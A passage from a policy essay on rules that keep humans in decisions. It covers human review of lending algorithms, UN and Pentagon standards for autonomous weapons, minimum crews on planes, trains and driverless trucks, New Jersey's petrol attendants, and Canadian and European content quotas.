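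To find out whether officers improve decisions, a regulator has to compare the decisions the AI makes alone with those it makes together with the officers. Many rules require a human to make the final decision but require only the algorithm to be tested for accuracy and bias, as the legal scholar Talia Gillis points out in ECGI's *Regulating for "humans-in-the-loop"* (2022). In her model with Jann Spiess and Bryce McLaughlin, removing gender or race from an algorithm's data can even increase disparities if the person who uses its predictions is biased.

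## Human control over weapons

Keeping people in decisions is probably a greater competitive disadvantage in war than anywhere else, because a side that waits ten minutes for a person's approval may already have lost. A minimum review time works for loans because a borrower can wait that long. States have discussed a common rule for weapons since 2014 but have not agreed on a binding one.

### When there is no time to ask

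Suppose a ship detects ten missiles 20 kilometres away, each flying at 700 metres a second. They will arrive in about 29 seconds, so an officer who needs 10 seconds to approve each interception can approve only two. Navies automated this decision decades ago. The Phalanx, an American naval gun in service since 1980, can track and shoot at missiles by itself once the crew has switched it on.

Pilots steer most small drones by radio, so an enemy who jams the signal cuts the human off from the weapon. Kateryna Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, estimates that autonomous guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Ten hits would then take 13 or 14 drones instead of 50 to 100. A pilot usually still picks the target and the software steers only the last stretch, but letting the software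 pick the target too is a small step. Both armies in Ukraine also fly drones on long fibre-optic cables, which jammers cannot affect. This sometimes lets them keep pilots in control, although the cable limits the drone's range and can snag.

Armed forces have a strong reason to automate before they know whether their rivals will, because a sunk ship is a permanent loss, while a lender may win back lost customers. In June 2026 President Trump directed the US military to adopt AI faster, according to Weaver (2026) in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. In September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare, to be led by a four-star officer. The command aims to fix a purchasing system that cannot keep pace with technology, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*. By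 early December its planners had near-term deadlines, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

### From meaningful human control to the UN text

Article 36, a British campaign group, proposed *meaningful human control* in 2013 as the standard for autonomous weapons. Under this standard, a human must have enough knowledge, time and authority to govern the use of force. The word "meaningful" excludes cases where a soldier presses a button whenever a computer prompts them, without knowing what the weapon will hit.

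Governments took up the question under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks from informal meetings of experts in 2014. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* recounts that states agreed in 2019 that humans must remain responsible for decisions about using lethal autonomous weapons. Responsibility is weaker than control, however, because a general can be responsible for an attack without knowing about it.

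By December 2025 the experts' draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", wording that lets the amount and timing of control vary. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair of the talks, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had asked delegates whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and attacks a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise control beforehand. The draft states that such control "is needed" and lists measures that states "should" take to ensure it. It prohibits outright only weapons that armies cannot use within the laws of war, and attacks whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as those laws require.

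The United States has its own standard in Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy from 2012 that the Biden administration rewrote in 2023. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats explained in Geneva in 2018 that this requires people to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not to control it manually.

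The Directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks, such as the Phalanx. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if the military need is urgent. To address jamming, the 2012 version prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing new targets by themselves after losing contact with their operators.

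The three formulas make different demands:

| | Meaningful human control, as Article 36 spelled it out in 2016 | The UN draft of December 2025 | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before an attack** | Predictable, reliable technology; a user who understands the weapon, the target and the surroundings | Legal review, realistic tests and training; limits on targets, area, duration and number of attacks | Design that allows human judgement; tests; senior review of most autonomous weapons |
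| **During an attack** | Timely human judgement, with a chance to intervene | No significant change to the mission without a human; a way to deactivate the weapon, or a self-destruct or shut-off mechanism | Attacks stay within the time and area the commander intended, or the weapon stops or asks |
| **After an attack** | People answer for the result | States investigate possible violations and hold individuals accountable | Other Pentagon rules cover investigations |

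None of the three always requires a person to approve each target. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy tanks inside a ten-kilometre square for two hours. The commander has chosen the type of target, the place and the time, but nobody decides whether to attack any particular vehicle. The lending manager who sets an AI's goal once is in a similar position, though the commander sets much tighter limits.

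Under the UN draft, this drone could be lawful even if jamming cut its link, provided it shut itself off after the two hours. The draft avoids most of the competitive disadvantage because the weapon never has to wait for a person, but it also gives up much of what people who want a human in the loop care about.

The American standard may change soon. Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update the Directive within 90 days, but the government had not published a new version by late September, according to InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Washington Post investigation. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that there is still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

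### What the September session cut

The expert group had to finish its text by consensus in September 2026. On the last day, American and Russian diplomats demanded changes for about 15 hours in a closed session. InternetUA reports that each of the two delegations brought about ten lawyers, and that smaller delegations could not keep up. Human Rights Watch and IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) describe what the group removed:

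- a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI
- references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability
- the reference to ethical considerations
- references to the design and development of weapons
- references to international law other than humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war.

The first cut removed the provision closest to requiring a human in the loop. The cut to design matters because a commander cannot exercise control that engineers did not build into the weapon. If a drone has no way to receive a recall order, a rule about its use cannot enable a commander to recall it.

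The final text still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and Human Rights Watch considered it a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations. It also prevents states from escaping the definition of an autonomous weapon by calling an automatic mode a backup. The chair explained that a weapon counts as autonomous if it can operate that way, whatever its designers intended.

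But states disagree about what they accepted. According to a United Nations transcript of the session, Turkey said for the record that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

### Six days in November

The CCW's 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the text. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026).

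Support for a treaty had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition that campaigns for a ban. A year later there were 76, and during the conference the coalition counted 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The 98 include states that were only open to a binding instrument, so some of the increase may come from a looser definition.

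*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, backed by a clear majority, changed during the talks. By Thursday evening, all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. Overnight it became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3.30 a.m., "negotiate" had been replaced with "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

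The expert group now has a mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. According to Jurist, the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing law covers these weapons.

Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a statement (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the failure to agree on treaty negotiations. The talks have made some progress, but slowly. The 2021 conference told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", as Reaching Critical Will reported at the time. In 2023 they were asked to formulate elements of an instrument, and now they are asked to draft the instrument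 itself.

### Why consensus favours refusal

Seventy of the 76 states that supported negotiations in September were among the CCW's 128 parties. That is more than half, so a majority vote could have started treaty talks, but the CCW decides by consensus, which allows a single party to stop them.

The parties most likely to use this veto are those with the best autonomous weapons, because a common limit takes away their lead. They are like the lender whose owners do not care who decides, and consensus lets them choose whether there will be a mandate at all. Consensus also rewards holding out. Each time the majority weakened its proposal to win over Russia and the United States, those two countries had a reason to wait for the next concession.

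Voting would solve only part of the problem, since a treaty binds only the states that join it. The 98 states could write one elsewhere, as other groups did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. In den Bosch raised this possibility in an interview with Le Poidevin (2026), in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. But the treaty's members would be accepting limits that the strongest military powers had not, and several European states have recently left the landmine treaty because of Russian threats. A treaty without those powers might still make autonomous weapons less respectable, but its members would keep most of their competitive disadvantage.

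Even voluntary commitments have lost support. More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed a document on responsible military AI at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Only 35 of 85 participants signed its successor, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

### Why nuclear promises were easier

Some of the same powers have accepted human control over nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use these weapons.

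The two-lender game helps explain the difference. In that game, delegating is worthwhile only if v is smaller than c + t. For nuclear launch, the saving c is tiny because the decision hardly ever arises and needs few people. The advantage t is also small for a state with missile submarines, which can retaliate even after an attack and so gains little by launching a few seconds sooner. The value of a human decision, v, is enormous. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was false. Leaders also don't want to give up their own authority. Each state would probably keep a person in the decision without any agreement, so it gives up very little by promising to do so.

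For the same reason, the promises are weak evidence that states would accept limits on weapons they want to automate. No inspectors verify them, and the statement by Biden and Xi does not mention the systems that warn a leader of an attack. A president with six minutes to respond to an AI's warning would formally make the decision but would have little information independent of the AI. The incentives could also change if AI made submarines easier to find, because a state that feared losing them would have more reason to launch quickly.

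### Would autonomous weapons spare civilians?

Russia opposes new rules on substance as well as procedure. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September that humanitarian law applies fully to weapons with AI, that states should choose their own methods of human control, and that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is a transcript of the meeting.

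The case against requiring human approval has some merit. A weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians is already illegal to use, whether or not it contains AI. A machine does not shoot out of panic or revenge, and it can risk being destroyed to check a target again. If autonomous weapons did make fewer mistakes than soldiers, requiring human approval could lead to more civilian deaths, even if every army followed the rule.

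In den Bosch told Le Poidevin that supporters of new rules see a gap in accountability, because the law places duties on states and people, not on machines. When a drone attacks a vehicle that no person selected, it may be hard to show that anyone broke the law. Existing law also does nothing about the competitive penalty for keeping people in an army's decisions, since it allows an opposing army to remove them.

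In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, the ICRC disputes the humanitarian argument, saying that the most technologically advanced recent wars have brought widespread devastation, not better outcomes for civilians. This doesn't show what those wars would have been like with older weapons. But the harm to civilians depends on the number of strikes as well as their accuracy. If automation cut the share of mistaken strikes from 10% to 5% and let an army carry out 400 strikes instead of 100, the number of mistaken strikes would double from 10 to 20.

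The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restrict the rest to certain targets, places and times. These rules could still allow a system like the Phalanx. As a precedent, the ICRC cites the CCW's ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted before the weapons became widespread. But autonomy is far more useful to armies than blinding lasers, so giving it up would put them at a greater disadvantage.

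### Twenty seconds per target

Recent targeting systems have kept a human in the loop, at least formally. In *'Lavender'* (2024), the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed Israeli intelligence officers about a system of that name, which marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target. The officers mostly checked that the target was a man, though they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The system had marked as many as 37,000 people, and at 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all of them in about 206 hours.

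The Israeli military disputed this account, saying that the system is a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts must examine each target independently. If the officers' account is right, their approval was the same hollow compliance that can occur among insurance doctors and loan officers, but with much worse consequences.

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, involved targeting on a larger scale. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), a Newsweek article, reports that Palantir's AI-enabled system Maven helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds on average. Many teams can work at once, so this rate is not a measure of how long anyone spent on a target. InternetUA reports that the military used Anthropic's chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets on the first day.

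One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, the company's model Claude had played in the strike.

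The role of AI in the school strike therefore remains unproven. If old intelligence was the main cause, a person reviewing the same files might well have approved the target too. A rule for such cases would have to specify how recent the information must be, who must check it, and who gives the final approval.

### A supplier that asked for limits

Companies that sell AI to armed forces can also lose business by insisting on human control. Anthropic asked the Pentagon to assure it that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from defence work.

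The courts have split over the government's response. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

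The company was harmed by holding to its limits alone, though the harm came from a customer with the powers of a state as well as from competition. A supplier that asked for no assurances would have avoided the dispute. If every AI company had to refuse the same uses, the Pentagon could not get around one company's limits by buying from another. The companies would take a legal risk by agreeing on such terms privately, as the antitrust suit over their slowdown statements shows. A law could bind them all, but the government would have to enforce limits that it refused as a customer.

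## Minimum crews on aircraft, trains and driverless vehicles

A minimum crew is the easiest human-involvement mandate to check. An inspector can spot a breach by finding one pilot in a cockpit that requires two, and a railroad can't make up for a missing conductor with a signed form. But counting people shows only that they are present. As machines take over the flying and driving, the required person may have less and less to do, and keeping them aboard needs some other justification.

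### Two pilots, one asleep

European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet, and in any other aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. US airlines must also use at least two. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed relaxing these requirements in two stages. In *extended minimum-crew operations*, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept, which could reduce the number of pilots needed on long flights. In *single-pilot operations*, the aircraft would have only one pilot from take-off to landing.

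The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of both ideas. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that one pilot in cruise is as safe as two. They drew on published research, industry interviews, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments.

The autopilot would fly throughout the cruise, so the second pilot's main job is to check the first. In one simulated emergency, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned. A colleague can also notice when a pilot falls ill. In an older simulation, this took about 90 seconds on average, with a range of 30 seconds to 4 minutes. Rutten and colleagues found no monitoring equipment that could detect illness as well as a person, especially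 when a pilot was confused but still conscious.

A sleeping pilot is a poor backup because grogginess can last up to 35 minutes after waking, while a pilot who loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet has only 15 to 30 seconds to put on an oxygen mask. The pilot left alone may also struggle with fatigue. Each solo period would last 120 to 150 minutes, whereas the naps that pilots may already take in their seats are limited to 45 minutes. In the experiment on fatigue, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off.

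Some of the evidence was more favourable to the manufacturers. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a solo period, though the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. The experiment had few participants, and the manufacturers did not give the researchers details of the systems they were developing to support a lone pilot. The study therefore does not show whether a cockpit designed for one pilot could be as safe as today's two-pilot cockpit.

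Rutten and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that airlines with two pilots awake would be at much of a disadvantage. Assuming that the legal limits on pilots' working time stayed the same, they expected no economic benefit from the change. Airlines would have to pay for new equipment and training. If regulators later let two pilots cover flights that now need three, an airline that kept the third would be at a real disadvantage.

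EASA has since turned to testing "smart cockpit" technology with two pilots at the controls, and will consider smaller crews only if the technology proves useful in normal flights. AFM's *European Regulator Halts Single-Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) says the pause followed strong opposition from pilots' unions and that Airbus will probably continue its research. Cathay Pacific had worked with Airbus on flying the A350 with one pilot during cruise, and reports in 2021 gave 2025 as a possible starting date.

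The unions treated the study as a vindication. According to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, the international pilots' federation said that safety must not give way to "commercial convenience". Pilots also have an interest in protecting their jobs, but the study supports their safety argument for keeping the current cockpit crew.

Two pilots may not be enough if nobody checks what they are doing. Many pilots in the survey reported that they had fallen asleep on duty or seen a colleague do so, which an inspector counting the crew before departure would not have detected.

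### The second person on a freight train

American trains had crews of about five in the 1960s and two by the 1990s. Today the engineer drives, while the conductor manages the train as a whole, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. In April 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US rail safety regulator, issued *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements*, a rule that made two people the default minimum crew starting that June.

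The rule allows one-person crews on terms that depend on the railroad's size and cargo:

| Operation | How it can use one person |
|---|---|
| A small or mid-sized railroad that had already done so for two years | Notify the FRA and adopt safety measures |
| A small or mid-sized railroad starting to do so, without hazardous cargo | The same |
| One of the largest railroads, or any railroad starting to do so with hazardous cargo | Submit a risk assessment and get FRA approval |

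The safety measures include an alerter, a device that sounds an alarm and then brakes the train if the engineer stops responding. To get approval, a railroad must show that one person would be "as safe or safer than" two. The rule also exempts some tourist and passenger trains, and trains that an operator drives by remote control.

Six railroads and two trade groups sued. In *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule 2–1 on 11 August. The Trump administration had defended this Biden-era rule, and the engineers' union BLET thanked it for doing so.

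There is little evidence for the rule. When the FRA first proposed a two-person minimum in 2016, it admitted that it had no "reliable or conclusive statistical data" on whether one-person crews were more or less safe. It withdrew the proposal in 2019, saying that it still had no such data and that one-person crews might have contributed to the railroads' improving safety record. Another court threw out the withdrawal in 2021, mainly because the FRA had also tried to stop states from setting their own minimums. In 2024 the FRA still lacked the data to estimate the rule's benefits in dollars.

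The FRA's best-known example was the 2013 disaster at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, where a crude-oil train with a one-person crew derailed and killed 47 people. Canadian investigators could not conclude that crew size had contributed. The FRA also pointed out that accidents caused by human error had become over 40% more frequent between 2013 and 2022. But most American trains had at least two people aboard during those years, so the increase is weak evidence about trains with one. Reuters links the rule to public alarm over the 2023 derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, but that train had three people aboard.

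The FRA had better evidence about what conductors do. Positive Train Control, a system that can stop a train before a collision, does not perform eight of the conductor's safety functions. One former engineer described a conductor who ran out onto the nose of the locomotive to save a small child who had not reacted to the horn or bell. Other witnesses described conductors uncoupling cars to let an ambulance through a blocked crossing. These stories show that a second person can save lives, but not how often this happens or whether better equipment could do the same.

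The majority held that a regulator may act before it has statistics, because otherwise it would have to wait for enough crashes to produce them. Judge Branch, dissenting, objected that the FRA had reversed its position on largely the same evidence and had not identified any accident caused by having one person aboard instead of two.

With so little data, much depends on who has the burden of proof. In 2019 the lack of data left railroads free to cut their crews, but it could stop them if they had to prove from experience that smaller crews were as safe. Suppose two-person crews have one disaster per 100 million miles. To be 95% confident that one-person crews did no worse, a railroad would need to run them for about 300 million miles without a disaster, which would take 300 years at a million miles a year. The FRA accepts a risk assessment instead of such a record. The railroads called its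 standard "virtually impossible to satisfy in practice", but the court found no support for that claim.

The railroads and the FRA also disagreed about the cost. The FRA estimated $6.6 million over ten years, mostly for paperwork. It counted no extra wages for the largest railroads, since all their main-line trains already had at least two people. The railroads replied that the largest cost was the lost savings from not switching to one-person crews. Both can be right, because a mandate imposed before anyone delegates to machines costs little at first and more as the machines improve.

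The rule treats the largest railroads alike, but they also compete with trucks. According to a study they submitted, automation could give trucking a labour-cost advantage. If a trucking company can remove its only driver while a railroad has to keep two people, some freight will move to the roads. The FRA considered this concern and adopted the rule anyway. A rule can therefore remove the competitive penalty within an industry but create one between industries.

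### Firemen without a fire

American railroads had already spent decades arguing over crew members whose work had disappeared. On a steam locomotive, the fireman fed the fire and watched the boiler. Diesel locomotives have neither, but in 1937 the railroads signed an agreement with the unions to keep firemen on most of them. The unions argued that having a second person on lookout in the cab made trains safer. The railroads later called the practice featherbedding, meaning pay for unnecessary work.

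Many states had also passed full-crew laws. Arkansas required a crew of six on longer freight trains from 1907, including a fireman and three brakemen, but exempted railroads with less than 50 miles of track. In 1968 the US Supreme Court upheld the Arkansas laws, although a lower court had found that the extra workers did little for safety. The justices left it to legislators to weigh the safety of workers and the public against the cost to the railroads.

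The national dispute over firemen nearly caused a rail strike in 1963, and Congress imposed binding arbitration to prevent it. The arbitrators let the railroads abolish 90% of firemen's jobs on freight trains and in rail yards. Firemen with less than two years' service could be dismissed with severance pay. Those with two to ten years could keep working unless the railroad offered them a comparable job, and those with more than ten generally kept their positions until they retired or left. About 18,000 firemen's jobs disappeared in roughly two years. A 1972 agreement let the railroads eliminate most of the remaining jobs as the firemen in them left.

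State laws took longer to change. California's voters repealed their state's law in 1964, but railroads in Arkansas still employed firemen on diesels after the arbitrators had ruled the firemen unnecessary. A railroad could need a larger crew on one side of a state border than on the other.

The arbitrators let long-serving firemen keep their incomes but did not make the railroads hire successors. A crew minimum protects the position itself, so a railroad must keep filling it after everyone who held it when the machines arrived has retired.

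### A driver for the driverless truck

In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill requiring a trained human operator in autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds, which includes most commercial trucks. The state Senate approved it 36 to 2, and the Teamsters, the main truck drivers' union, campaigned for it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying existing law gave state regulators enough authority. He vetoed a similar bill in 2024.

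Kentucky's legislature legalised driverless vehicles in 2024 over the governor's veto, but required a licensed driver in the heaviest trucks until 31 July 2026. The delay gave companies time to prove the technology and drivers time to look for other work, but the requirement was set to expire whether or not the trucks were safe.

Boston councillors proposed in 2025 that driverless taxis should carry a human safety operator. A bill introduced in Congress the same year would instead let trucks cross state lines with nobody aboard, overriding state laws that forbid it. The override would matter in a national market, because a haulier that had to hire drivers in one state would otherwise compete with others that did not.

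A person in the driver's seat can satisfy a head count while playing almost no part in the journey. In spring 2025, the trucking company Aurora began hauling freight in Texas with no one in the cab. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, which made the trucks. Aurora said that the observer was not necessary for safety and that its system would still do all the driving.

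A person who must take over in an emergency, like the safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash, has a harder job, because long stretches with nothing to do prepare them poorly for a decision they must make in a second.

For taxis, the safety argument for a human driver has weakened considerably. Researchers at Waymo reported in 2025 that crashes causing serious injury or death were about 85% less frequent over 56.7 million driverless miles than among human drivers in the same cities. A law requiring a driver in those taxis would therefore need a justification other than the driver's safety record. The result is weak evidence about a 36-tonne truck on an icy motorway, because the study covered cars on city streets.

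### Safety, jobs and human control

A rule requiring a second crew member can lose its safety justification even while that person still prevents accidents. Suppose the second person halves the number of serious accidents, from two to one per 10 million miles. If better machines make trains 20 times safer and the second person still halves the number of accidents, it falls from 0.1 to 0.05 per 10 million miles. That person now prevents one accident every 200 million miles instead of one every 10 million, for the same wages. At some point the railroad would save more lives by spending the money on level crossings. If the second person distracts the first, or interferes with a machine that was right, safety becomes a reason to oppose the rule.

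The Federal Railroad Administration's rule lets a railroad drop the second crew member once it convinces the agency that one person is as safe as two. This is reasonable if safety is the only aim, but it gives no lasting protection to conductors or to people who think a human should always be in charge of a train.

Preserving jobs is a separate justification, and it is the reason for the "warm body" role on the list by Crootof and colleagues. Evidence about how well machines perform can't refute it, because it doesn't depend on the person improving anything. But there may be cheaper ways to help workers. If a second crew member costs a railroad $100,000 a year and provides no benefit besides the job, the railroad could pay that person $60,000 to retrain and still save $40,000. Some workers would refuse this trade because they value the work itself, and a government that abolished the jobs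 might never pay the compensation.

The third justification is that people should keep control of powerful machines even if the machines would do better alone. A crew minimum does little to ensure that control, because Aurora's observer would satisfy it without controlling anything. To keep people in control, a rule would have to give them decisions to make, such as whether to set off in a storm. Compliance would then be as hard to verify as compliance with a mandate on loan officers.

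Supporters of a crew minimum may hold all three views and still argue only about safety, because that is often the only reason the law allows. Congress gave the FRA power to make rules for railroad safety, so the agency could not have defended a two-person crew as a way to save jobs or keep humans in charge. The railroads accused it of trying to please a political constituency, but the court wanted more than "speculation and innuendo" to support that accusation. A legislature could openly give the other reasons. If it doesn't, a mandate that people support because they value human control may be overturned if a study of accident rates shows no safety benefit.

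### The petrol attendants of New Jersey

New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949. According to a well-known local account, a station owner named Irving Reingold opened a large self-service station and charged 18.9 cents a gallon when others charged 21.9. After failing to stop him by other means, his competitors persuaded the legislature to ban self-service. If the account is right, the ban removed a competitive penalty for station owners who wanted to keep their prices up, rather than for people who valued attendants.

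The law's official reasons are mostly about safety, including the risk of fire if drivers smoke or leave their engines running. Self-service has since become normal in almost every other state without widespread fires at petrol stations, so the fire risk is now a weak reason for the ban. The ban survives largely because people like it. In a 2022 Rutgers-Eagleton poll, 73% of New Jersey residents preferred to have someone pump their petrol.

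New Jersey had unusually low fuel taxes, so it is hard to tell how its ban on self-service petrol affected prices. Supporters of the ban liked to point out that petrol was for many years cheaper there than in neighbouring states. Oregon offers a better comparison, because it banned self-service in 1951 and then allowed it in rural counties in 2018. The economist Vitor Melo estimated that the 2018 change lowered prices there by about 4.4 cents a gallon, or roughly $20 a year for a driver who buys 450 gallons.

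The cost per gallon depends on how busy the attendant is. An attendant who costs $20 an hour adds 5 cents to each gallon when pumping 400 gallons an hour, and 40 cents when pumping 50. A quiet station may have to close at night rather than pay an attendant, which is why rural Oregon was the first part of the state to get an exemption.

In 2023 Oregon allowed self-service gas statewide, but stations in its more populous counties must still staff at least half of their pumps and charge the same price at staffed and self-service pumps. Without the price rule, a station could offer a discount to drivers who served themselves, and the attendants might soon have few customers. Lawmakers could do the same for loans by letting borrowers choose a machine's decision but forbidding lenders to charge them less for it, though borrowers in a hurry would still choose the machine.

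## Quotas for human-made culture

Oregon's rule that petrol stations must staff at least half their pumps is a quota. It reserves a share of sales for attendants and leaves the rest to competition, whereas a ban on self-service reserves every sale. In the two-lender game, requiring officers to decide 30% of applications would cost each lender about 0.3 in lost savings, compared with 1 under a full mandate.

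Governments have used quotas for decades to reserve airtime and catalogue space for national culture. They could do the same for work made by people.

### Who has to play what

France's radio quota protects a language. Under a 1994 law, at least 40% of the songs that private pop stations play during hours of significant listening must be in French or a regional language of France. At least half of those must be new releases or come from new talents. Stations that specialise in older songs or in young artists can follow different proportions. A Belgian's songs in French count towards the quota, but the French duo Daft Punk's songs in English did not.

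Under a 2018 directive, the European Union requires European works to make up at least 30% of the catalogues of video services such as Netflix. Services with a small turnover or audience are exempt. A work generally qualifies if most of its authors and workers live in Europe and European producers make or control it. "Europe" includes some countries outside the EU, so British series still count. In its guidelines, the European Commission counts titles rather than hours and treats each season of a series as one title. Services must also make European works prominent. The CRTC (2025), Canada's broadcasting regulator, lists ways to do this, such as a dedicated section or a minimum share of the promotional banners.

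In Canada, at least 35% of the popular songs that a commercial radio station plays each week must be Canadian. The Government of Canada's *Radio Regulations, 1986* (1986) apply the same minimum separately to weekdays between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. French-language stations must also sing mostly in French: 65% of their popular vocal songs over the week. A song generally counts as Canadian if it passes two of the four tests in the CRTC's *The MAPL system*:

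- **Music:** a Canadian composed all of it.
- **Artist:** a Canadian is the main performer.
- **Performance:** the recording took place wholly in Canada, or the song was performed there and broadcast live.
- **Lyrics:** a Canadian wrote all of them.

Film and television have a separate points system. Under a revised policy that takes effect once new regulations are in force, the CRTC (2025) gives two points each for a Canadian director, screenwriter or showrunner, and one each for jobs such as lead performer, composer and picture editor. A production needs at least 60% of the points available for the jobs it uses, though the threshold also depends on who owns the copyright. At 60%, a film with nine points available needs six. Canadians must also fill at least one of the two lead roles and either direct or write. A Canadian setting or character can earn a bonus point.

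### What the quotas achieved

Canadians hear much less Canadian music when they choose the songs themselves. In 2023, Canadian artists had 10.2% of streams among the 10,000 most-streamed songs in Canada, according to the CRTC's notice. In Quebec, 8.5% of the top 10,000 were in French. These figures aren't exactly comparable with the radio quotas, since a song by a Canadian artist can fail the MAPL test. But the gap is so large that the quotas very probably put more Canadian music on the radio. They don't seem to have created a taste for it that carries over to streaming, although listeners might have streamed even less Canadian music without them.

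The evidence on production comes mostly from people with a stake in the rules. Many participants in the CRTC's *Industry Discussions on Canadian Content Definitions for the Audio Sector* said MAPL had helped in the past. Global News' *It's time to update the definition of Canadian content* says things went so well that the regulator raised the minimum to 35%, and that some stations offered 40% or more to win a licence. Canadian music might have grown anyway, as recording became cheaper and American audiences became easier to reach.

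It is even harder to credit a quota for exports, because foreign stations don't have to follow it. Bryan Adams's 1991 album *Waking Up the Neighbours* sold millions of copies around the world, yet most of its songs didn't count as Canadian because Adams had written them with a foreigner and recorded them mainly abroad. Canada then changed its rules to accept such collaborations.

### Songs after midnight

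A station that thinks its listeners prefer foreign hits has a reason to play the required songs when few people are listening. According to the encyclopedia article *Canadian content*, Canadian FM stations put them in blocks in the early morning or after midnight. The weekday minimum now limits this. The regulations also define the broadcast day as 6 a.m. to midnight, so a Canadian song played at 2 a.m. doesn't count toward the quota.

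Stations must play the songs in full, but the quota counts songs, not minutes. A station that plays 35 Canadian songs of three minutes each and 65 foreign songs of four minutes each meets the 35% minimum, although Canadian songs fill less than 29% of its music time.

French stations found another easy way to comply, which was to play a few French hits over and over. Under a 2016 amendment, if a station's ten most-played French songs make up more than half of its French plays, the plays above that half no longer count toward the quota. Suppose a station plays 1,000 songs a week, 400 of them in French, and its top ten account for 300 of the 400. The 100 plays above half are discounted, so only 300 count, and the station is at 30% instead of the required 40%.

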